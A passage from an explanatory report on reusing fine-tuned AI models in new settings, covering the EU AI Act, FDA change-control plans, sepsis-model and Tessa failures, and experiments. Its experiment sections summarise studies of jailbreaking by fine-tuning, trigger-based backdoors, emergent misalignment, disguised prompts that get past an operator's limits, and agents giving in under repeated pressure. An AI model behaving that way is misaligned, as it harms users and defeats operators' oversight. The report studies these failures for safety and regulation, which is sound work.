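where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of text that the model processes in training. Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The hospital fine-tunes it on 100,000 messages of 200 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens and about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is four millionths of the original amount. To reach a third, the hospital would need 5 trillion tokens, or 25 billion messages of that length.

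Few people who fine-tune a model would come near the threshold, even when fine-tuning makes the model much better at a particular job, as it did in the studies of patient messages.

A change of use also doesn't count toward the threshold, since each of the three moves uses 0% of the original computing power. But a company could cross it by training a model on a vast amount of extra text for the job the model already does.

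The guidelines are meant to identify who has to document a general-purpose model, and a numerical threshold is useful for that because a modifier can check it without running any tests. But it would be a poor way to decide when a model needs a new safety evaluation, since the amount of training is a weak indicator of who will rely on the model or what will happen if it is wrong.

### The three moves under the AI Act

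The table covers cases where the high-risk duties have started to apply and no exemption for older systems is available. It includes two possibilities because the status of the hospital's sorting tool is uncertain.

| | If the sorting tool is already high-risk | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Move A: another hospital | New assessment if the stated purpose covers only the first hospital; probably none if it covers hospitals in general | Same task, so no new duty under Annex III; medical device law may require outside assessment |
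| Move B: answering patients | New assessment | Depends on medical device law; the hospital must tell patients that they are dealing with AI |
| Move C: screening workers | New assessment by the employer | First assessment by the employer |

Whether Move A requires a new assessment depends on how the first hospital worded its purpose statement. With the narrow wording, on a strict reading, the second hospital would be modifying the intended purpose and would become the provider of a new system. With the broader wording, the move would probably need no new assessment, even though the second hospital's patients would differ just as much from the first's.

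Medical device law could also affect Move A. If the first hospital relied on the exemption for devices made in-house, it would lose that exemption by giving a copy to a separate legal entity. The copy might then need an outside assessment that the original didn't need, and that requirement could make the copy high-risk under the AI Act. But if one legal entity ran both hospitals, the transfer wouldn't end the exemption, even if the hospitals served very different populations.

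In Move B, the hospital remains the provider of its own system. If the sorting tool was high-risk, this is clearly a substantial modification, because the tool has a new task and no nurse checks its output. If it wasn't, Move B could receive less outside scrutiny than Move A, even though it is more dangerous. Software that tells a patient what to do about her symptoms is probably a medical device, but the hospital might still rely on the in-house exemption because it hasn't transferred the software to anyone. The software would have to meet the Medical Device Regulation's general safety requirements, but no outside body would check this before the first reply went out.

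The hospital would at least have to tell patients that they were communicating with an AI system, unless this was obvious. That duty has applied since August 2026. Disclosure lets patients treat the answers with more caution, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

Move C is the clearest case. Annex III covers AI systems for decisions about promotion and dismissal, so the employer would become a provider whether or not the sorting tool was already high-risk. It would have to assess the risks to workers' fundamental rights, arrange human oversight and show that the system was accurate enough for its new purpose. It would also have to register the system in an EU database before using it, which would make the screening easier for regulators to find.

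However, the AI Act lets providers of employment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. As with the GDPR's compatibility test, the party that wants the new use would be the first to judge it. An employer that had already decided to go ahead would be unlikely to assess the screening honestly, even though an honest assessment might well show that it was unacceptable.

The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions does not clearly stop Move C either. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, but the employer is reading text. Workers would have to rely on data protection, employment and discrimination law to prevent the screening altogether.

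### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law has long linked new reviews to changes of use. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules define a device's "intended use" as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include labels, advertisements and spoken statements. Many devices reach the market through "clearance", for which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under federal rules (21 CFR 807.81), the maker of a cleared device needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification has two similar parts.

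These rules suit a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission each time. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

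- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

If the hospital's sorting tool had such a plan, the plan might include retraining the model on messages from a new hospital. The protocol could require clinicians there to label a sample of local messages that were not used in training. It would also set the share of urgent messages that the model had to place near the top of the queue. If the retrained model missed that target, the hospital would not introduce it. The FDA's guidance allows modifications that differ between sites, so a plan could in principle cover adaptation to each new hospital.

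A plan of this kind would suit Move A, but it couldn't cover Move B or C, because the FDA expects the device to stay within its intended use. A maker can't get advance approval to turn a sorting tool into an adviser to patients or a way of screening employees.

Change control plans reduce delay without giving up testing, which makes them a good model for routine changes of setting. They depend on the regulator choosing the right tests before it has seen the new data. They also need someone who remains responsible for the device. A company that runs its model on its own servers can test and install each update, but if a hospital downloads a weights file from a public website, there may be nobody else to carry out the plan, in which case the hospital would have to take over that responsibility.

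### Off-label use

American law gives doctors much more freedom than manufacturers over unapproved uses of medical products. A doctor may use a drug or device "off-label", for a purpose the FDA has not approved, if she judges that it will help her patient. The federal statute on medical devices says that it doesn't interfere with this part of medical practice (21 U.S.C. 396). But the manufacturer generally may not promote the unapproved use. Under the FDA's rules, a firm's knowledge that doctors use its product off-label does not by itself show that the firm intends that use.

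The limits on promotion are contested. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug company's sales representative because the government had prosecuted him for truthful speech. The FDA has since explained how firms can share scientific information about unapproved uses with health professionals. But a professional may still use a product in an unapproved way for a patient's benefit, while the company needs approval to sell it for that use.

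Off-label use lets doctors treat patients whom a strict rule binding products to their purposes could leave untreated. Manufacturers often have little reason to pay for trials in children or in people with rare diseases, and doctors need to treat those patients without waiting for trials. A hospital model may likewise be useful for something its developers never considered.

Evidence on drugs suggests that off-label prescribing is safest when doctors have good research to rely on. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each prescription. After adjusting for other differences, they found that adverse events were 44% more frequent with off-label use than with approved use, but there was no clear difference when strong scientific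 evidence supported the off-label use. The study was observational and concerned drugs, not software, but it gives some support to allowing new uses provided that someone has tested them.

Under the AI Act, a deployer that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties. There are good reasons for treating the deployer more strictly. The doctor has a licence to lose, owes a duty to the patient and can stop the treatment if it goes wrong, while an organisation can apply a model to thousands of people it never meets.

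A limited version of the off-label rule could still work for AI. A nurse might ask the hospital's model to draft a reply to one patient, check every sentence against the patient's record, and rewrite the draft before sending it. She would be departing from the tool's stated purpose, but exercising the kind of judgement that justifies off-label prescribing. The hospital couldn't use the same argument for Move B, because nobody reads those replies before they go out.

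The employer in Move C has an even weaker claim. A doctor departs from the label to benefit the patient, who bears the risk and normally consents. The employer would use the model for its own benefit while its workers bore the risk.

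## What experiments show about models outside their domain

Product safety law requires a new assessment when a system's purpose changes because a system that is safe in one use may be unsafe in another. Experiments with language models show several ways this can happen. The hospital compared the urgency levels its model gave with those the nurses had given, a test that would have missed most of these failures.

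### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Customers who then fine-tune the models on their own material can undo part of that training, even when the material is harmless.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions, which covered 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Llama's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on the same data.

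Deliberate attacks did more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 500 of them into the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the rate before fine-tuning, and using 1,000 did not lower it further.

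Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight more recent chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

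How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. In the main experiment, which used seven of the models, refusals weakened in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca. Training on school maths problems weakened them in only one of the seven models, and training on medical exam questions in none. When asked how to rob a bank, one Llama model refused before fine-tuning and began listing steps after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but it still refused when trained on 1,600 maths problems instead.

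This is fairly reassuring for the hospital, whose training data resemble exam questions more than general instructions. But *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two older models succeeded more often after the models were trained on maths, code or SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Labelling short texts is close to what the hospital's model does. Results also varied by chance in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where training runs that differed only in their random starting point ended a median of 5 points apart, and up to 26. A second hospital that retrained the model on its own messages therefore couldn't assume its version would be as safe as the first.

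Cao and colleagues also looked at why refusals weaken. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple detector that uses the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, however, its readings for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. At that point, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% in the others. The models still had the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often.

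Repairs may therefore be possible without reteaching a model what is harmful. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) extracted a pattern linked to safe behaviour from an original model and added it to the weights of fine-tuned versions. In a group of small Llama models, this raised safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points the models had lost. In a group of Qwen models, however, safety gains tended to come with more refusals of harmless requests or weaker general ability.

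Not every study finds that fine-tuning does lasting damage to a model's safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two larger models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest had become less safe on average. Cao and colleagues stopped training after 1,600 examples, so they may have measured some models when harmful answers were near their peak.

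The result also depended on which unsafe questions were used. One Llama model trained on maths looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models trained to answer with a single letter, or with yes or no, often answered the safety questions in the same way. The automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Largely for this reason, one Qwen model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% after training on multiple-choice questions. The hospital's model learned to reply with one of four urgency levels, so a standard safety test might produce an equally misleading score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the model's task.

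Published models vary in safety as much as experimental ones. Han and Takahashi compared public fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model with the original. One version built to call other software scored 5.7 points lower on safety, while another, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points higher. Their sample included models that people had made unsafe on purpose, so its average is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning. Still, the spread is a good reason not to infer a model's safety from its parent's. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two small models tuned for step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to more than half of the test questions. On one of the benchmarks, small models without that tuning did so for 11% to 22% of questions. The models differed in size and origin, so the tuning may not be the cause.

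The hospital's original test contained no harmful requests, so it could not have revealed weakened refusals. Good results might even have hidden the problem. *SPQR* (2025) calls this kind of loss "silent", because a model's output quality often stays steady or improves after fine-tuning while harmful behaviour returns.

Weakened refusals would hardly affect Move A as long as the second hospital's software accepts only the four urgency levels. They would matter a great deal in Move B, where a patient in crisis might ask the model for something dangerous and get an answer. In Move C, they would make the model more convenient for the employer.

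### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or otherwise badly at odds with human interests. The original model gave no such answers.

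Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. When they trained a model on similar requests answered with secure code, its other behaviour stayed normal, as it did when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to change the model's other behaviour, which changed when the examples showed an assistant quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

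Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so much more often than the insecure-code model but was far less likely to produce hostile views that no one had asked for. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a failure to refuse harmful requests, and a test made up only of such requests could miss it.

In later work, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

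The hospital's sorting model has little in common with these cases, because nurses labelled its training messages in good faith, which makes the data more like the secure code. The risk is greater in Move B if the hospital fine-tunes the model again on its archive of replies to patients. A few mistaken replies among thousands of good ones are very different from a dataset of bad advice, but the hospital should still have clinicians check a sample before training. An employer in Move C might train the model to befriend workers and draw out signs of illness. The training examples would then show an assistant deceiving its user, much as the insecure code did, so the model might behave badly in other ways too.

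A test of urgency levels could not have detected any of this, and even a broader test can miss bad behaviour that depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request, and its hostile answers also appeared only with the marker. Qi and colleagues had already trained a model whose refusals depended on a trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions in an ordinary test, but to 63.3% when they added three made-up words. Someone has to plant a trigger of this kind, so the risk is lower for a hospital that copies a model from a trusted partner than for one that downloads it from a stranger.

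### Answering questions outside the job

An off-purpose request falls outside the job an assistant was set up to do, whether or not it is harmful. A hospital's booking assistant that solves a patient's maths homework does no damage, but it has gone outside the limits its operator set, and it may do so again when asked about a drug dose.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to an assigned job. They created 21 assistants, including ones for medical scheduling, banking and human resources, by giving general models written instructions about what to answer and what to decline. Each assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 outside it, the latter mostly factual questions from academic subjects. The researchers then had another model reword the off-topic questions to look as if they belonged to the job, without changing what they asked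 for. They repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi.

The overall score combines the share of on-topic questions accepted, A, with the share of off-topic questions refused, R, which is the average of the rates for plain and disguised questions:

score = 2AR / (A + R).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low, so an assistant can't score well by answering everything or refusing everything. The table gives some of the English results, in per cent.

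| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Mistral (24 billion weights) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
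| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 100 | 25 | 2 | 24 |

These models are now more than a year old, and the best of them already did well. But the models a hospital can download and fine-tune are more like those in the lower half of the table. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its domain. Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further.

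Answering one off-topic question could also make a model more likely to answer another. In a follow-up test with the human resources assistant, the researchers first asked a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to answer, then asked another off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from almost 100% to 53% for plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones.

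Lei and colleagues tried two simple remedies, each a short instruction to the model added after the user's question. The first is to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. The second is to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which tends to remove the disguise.

The reminder raised Llama-3.3's overall score from 54 to 95 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 65 to 92. Rewriting the question instead raised their scores to 77 and 83. GPT-5, which had less room to improve, gained about three points from either method.

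Some models got worse. A Gemma model's score fell from 64 to 51 with the reminder and to 57 with rewriting. The reminder also reduced the share of legitimate questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97% to 57%. In Hindi, the Mistral model with the reminder accepted only 19% of on-topic questions. A hospital that tested the remedy only in its main language might leave patients who speak other languages with an assistant that refused to help them.

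The sorting tool can't fail in this way while its software accepts only four outputs. The problem begins with Move B, when the model starts writing to patients, and a test of urgency levels wouldn't detect it. Lei and colleagues tested general models with written instructions, so their results don't show whether a fine-tuned model would keep to its job better or worse.

Better refusal of off-purpose requests would not prevent Move C, because the employer would write its own instructions and make looking for signs of mental illness the assistant's job. A model that always followed its operator's instructions would therefore screen the workers.

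### When a new job needs different answers

A model may also be unable to do the new job at all. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) studied software that works out what a user wants, such as recognizing that "what's my balance?" is a request for the account balance. They compared RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they fine-tuned for this task, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that they gave only a list of the possible answers.

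For their main test, they divided 150 kinds of request into two imaginary applications of 75 each. They trained RoBERTa on the first application and then tried both models on both applications.

| Test | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First application, accuracy | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Second application, accuracy | 0% | 93.9% |
| Flight enquiries, accuracy | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| Requests outside the list, share recognised | 58.1% | 85.6% |
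| Typical response time | 2.4 milliseconds | 981 milliseconds |

RoBERTa scored zero on the second application because it could choose only from the 75 answers it had learned, and none of them was correct there. Developers could fix this by labelling new examples and retraining the model. The general model did almost equally well on both applications without any training, as long as it was given the right list of possible answers, and this result is more informative than RoBERTa's zero.

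General models have an advantage when the list of answers changes between places or when users ask for things that aren't on it. They may also cope better with garbled input. When Rodrigues and Vas added heavy noise to computer-generated speech and transcribed it automatically, Claude Haiku identified 92.5% of requests correctly, against 80% for a simple classifier based on word counts. Rodrigues and Vas did not report that test for RoBERTa.

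Fine-tuned models still do better than general models at a stable job with plenty of labelled examples, as the flight enquiries show, and they are far faster and cheaper to run. In the studies described earlier, they were also better at judging how urgent patients' messages were. A hospital considering Move A therefore shouldn't assume that a general model would be safer just because it is more adaptable, but should compare both on messages from its own patients.

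The hospital's model is a language model, so with different instructions it might handle new categories better than RoBERTa did. But the software around it accepts only four urgency levels. If the second hospital uses the same four, the model won't score zero. It will give every message a plausible level, including kinds of messages that weren't in its training data, and staff may take a long time to notice the mistakes. A complete failure would be safer in one respect, because staff would notice it on the first day.

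Suppose the second hospital has a maternity ward and wants some messages to go straight to a midwife. The model has no midwife category, so it will put those messages in the general queue at the closest of its four levels. The first hospital's test could not have shown this, because the correct answer for every message in it was one of those levels.

Moves B and C both require a new kind of output. High accuracy in assigning urgency levels is almost no evidence that the model can write a safe reply for the hospital or recognise depression in office emails for the employer. If the employer kept the old output and treated "urgent" as a sign of depression, it would be measuring something else, since a patient with chest pain is urgent too.

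### Tasks that cross from one domain to another

The assistants in these experiments only produced text or labels. Agents can also act, such as by sharing a file or making a payment, and a single task may take them through several systems with different rules. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models as agents in simulated workplaces. A simulated user tried to get each agent to break the rules and changed tactics in response to its answers. The conversations averaged about 15 turns. Of the 35 scenarios, 25 stayed within one domain, such as finance or software operations, and 10 crossed domains.

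All 13 models had their highest rate of unsafe actions in the scenarios that crossed domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3% in those scenarios, compared with 1% to 2% in the single domains reported. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 6%, compared with 2% to 5%, and Mistral Large 3's was 64%, compared with 54% to 61%.

For every model, the failure rate across domains was only one to three points above the rate in its worst single domain. Asif and colleagues warn that the scenarios and types of attack also differed between domains, so crossing a boundary may not have caused the extra failures. Their agents were also general models under attack, and none had been fine-tuned for one domain and moved to another. The result is therefore weak evidence about moving a specialised model.

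Other comparisons in *BLINDSPOT* are more useful because they changed one condition while keeping the scenarios and attacks the same. GPT-4o acted unsafely in 5% of cases when limited to one turn of conversation, but in 22% over the full conversation. Letting actions have lasting effects in the simulated workplace raised the rate of unsafe actions for every model, by 1 to 14 percentage points, compared with a text-only version. GPT-4o also later gave in after 27% of its initial refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so after 5%.

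These results are most relevant to Move B. The hospital's original test used single messages, each with one correct urgency level, so it didn't test how the model responds when a patient presses it to change its answer. If the hospital also let the model look up records or book appointments, someone might claim to be a patient's daughter and keep asking until the model disclosed a diagnosis. The results hardly affect Move A, which adds no conversation and no new powers. They are also of little use for judging Move C, because *BLINDSPOT* counts breaches of the operator's rules, and the employer's rules would allow the screening.

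A hospital preparing for Move B would also have to check what the agent did. Asif and colleagues missed 22% of the unsafe outcomes when they judged conversations by the agent's final response alone, because an agent may reply cautiously after sharing a file it shouldn't have.

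## What has happened when deployed models were moved

Laboratory experiments can show how a model might fail in a new setting, but not how often models fail when organisations move them. The best field evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Most of these models are much simpler than language models, and most of the moves resemble Move A, in that the model does the same task at another hospital. The evidence on moves like Move B is mainly single incidents.

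### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Epic developed it on data from three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The University of Michigan's hospital system was not one of the three. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers there tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

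Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

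The move to a new hospital explains only part of this gap, because the researchers also measured performance differently. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

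In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the model's measured accuracy at the same hospital depended on when the scores were taken. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also left out scores from after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. The model's apparent accuracy had come largely from data that clinicians produced once they suspected sepsis. That weakness may well have existed at the original three organisations too, so a new evaluation can reveal a mistake in the first one as well as a problem with the move.

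Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. The company and its critics agreed that each hospital had to test the model for itself. The Michigan study needed only stored scores and patient records, so a hospital could have run a similar test before showing clinicians any alerts.

### Newer tests at new hospitals

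Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can fine-tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version outperformed the first in all four, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the results still differed a good deal from place to place.

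| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds matter most to a hospital that wants to borrow a model. Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, whereas Emory could do so at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold along with the software, it would have missed many more patients without any visible fault in the software. The same could happen in Move A if the second hospital kept the first one's cut-offs between urgency levels.

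All four systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so the study can't show what happens when a hospital installs it unchanged. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, avoided that problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe training Epic's second version on local records and running it for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who most needed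 the model. The overall figure was higher because many of the other visits were by people who soon went home, and they are easier to tell from patients with sepsis.

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, is the clearest case of a model that still performed well at other hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model, apparently without retraining, had an AUC between 0.906 and 0.960 on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, about as good as at Duke. Several of the researchers work at Duke. The study used old records, so nobody in Ohio had yet acted on the alerts.

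Even here, how well the model transferred depends on the measure. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports results with each department's alert threshold set so that one alert in five was correct. At that setting, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at a small standalone one, which had the highest AUC of the four. Sepsis was probably rarer there, so keeping one alert in five correct allowed few alerts.

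Other recent studies mostly found that accuracy fell. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (2025) found that models for diagnosing appendicitis in children did worse at a second hospital, although retraining showed promise. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (2026) tested a model that predicts how well people will manage everyday activities. The model lost accuracy among nursing home residents, especially in longer-term predictions, but adapting it to local data recovered much of the loss. In both studies, testing at the new site also helped to show what fixing the models would require.

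### Why accuracy falls

The most obvious cause is that the patients differ. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The second version seems better at recognising sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops during a long stay. That puts specialist hospitals, which treat the most complicated patients, at a disadvantage.

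Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get blood counts, and Epic's second version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without one. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition before the model had produced a usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures, so the AUC doesn't reflect the cases that the model could not have caught.

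Differences between patients don't always fully explain why a model does worse at a new hospital. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025) trained models at several hospitals and tested each one at the others. Most did worse at the other hospitals, and correcting statistically for differences in the patients' recorded characteristics hardly helped. The same entry in a record may mean different things in different hospitals. A second hospital therefore can't conclude that a model will work just because its patients have similar ages and illnesses.

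The last cause, and the hardest to detect from within the first hospital, is that a model may learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the illness. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34% of the images from one system and about 1% of those from the other. A model could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and guessing "pneumonia" for every image from the system with the higher rate gave an AUC of 0.86.

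A model trained on images from both hospital systems scored 0.93 on new images from those systems, but 0.82 on images from a third. When the researchers balanced the training data so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the model did about as well on the third system's images as on those from the first two. The original model had therefore probably been recognising which hospital an image came from, as well as signs of pneumonia.

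Newer models have the same problem. Developers of models for examining tissue samples now start from large general-purpose ones, as the hospital did with its language model. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these general-purpose models and found that their internal representations predicted an image's medical centre more accurately than its cancer type. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the confusion came from other images from the same centre.

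The message-sorting model could learn a shortcut too. Suppose the first hospital's website adds a clinic's name to each message, and most messages to the heart clinic are urgent. The model might rely on the clinic's name instead of the patient's description of symptoms. Messages held back from training would carry the same names, so the shortcut would also work on the hospital's own test. A test on the second hospital's messages, which have no clinic names, would reveal the shortcut.

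### Tessa

Tessa is the best-known chatbot to fail after being moved to a new setting, and both its software and its users had changed. Originally, it gave women aged 18 to 30 a course in preventing eating disorders, using rules to choose among replies its designers had written.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven reviewers read transcripts of the chatbot, Tessa, that included 52,129 comments from users. They found some alarming replies. One user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. The team rewrote such replies and found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of comments.

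That evidence was about a fixed script. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers to users' questions, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Cass said its contract with the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that offered Tessa to the public, covered the change. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it.

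In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced that it was closing its telephone helpline, and promoted the chatbot Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell pointed out that this might sound harmless to most people, but a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

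The designers had also not built Tessa for users like Maxwell. They had screened 210 of the people in their study and excluded anyone who appeared to have an eating disorder already. They gave the people they excluded information about treatment, including how to reach NEDA's helpline. Once the helpline was closing, people like them were likely to end up with the chatbot. NEDA later said that it had made its decisions about the helpline and the chatbot separately, and had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection as the helpline.

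A new evaluation would very probably have caught the diet advice if the testers had asked what someone with an eating disorder might ask. Maxwell found it in one conversation. Repeating the designers' original checks on the scripted course might have missed it, because the course may not have changed. A duty to retest is also of little use if the supplier can change the product without telling the deployer, which NEDA says happened here.

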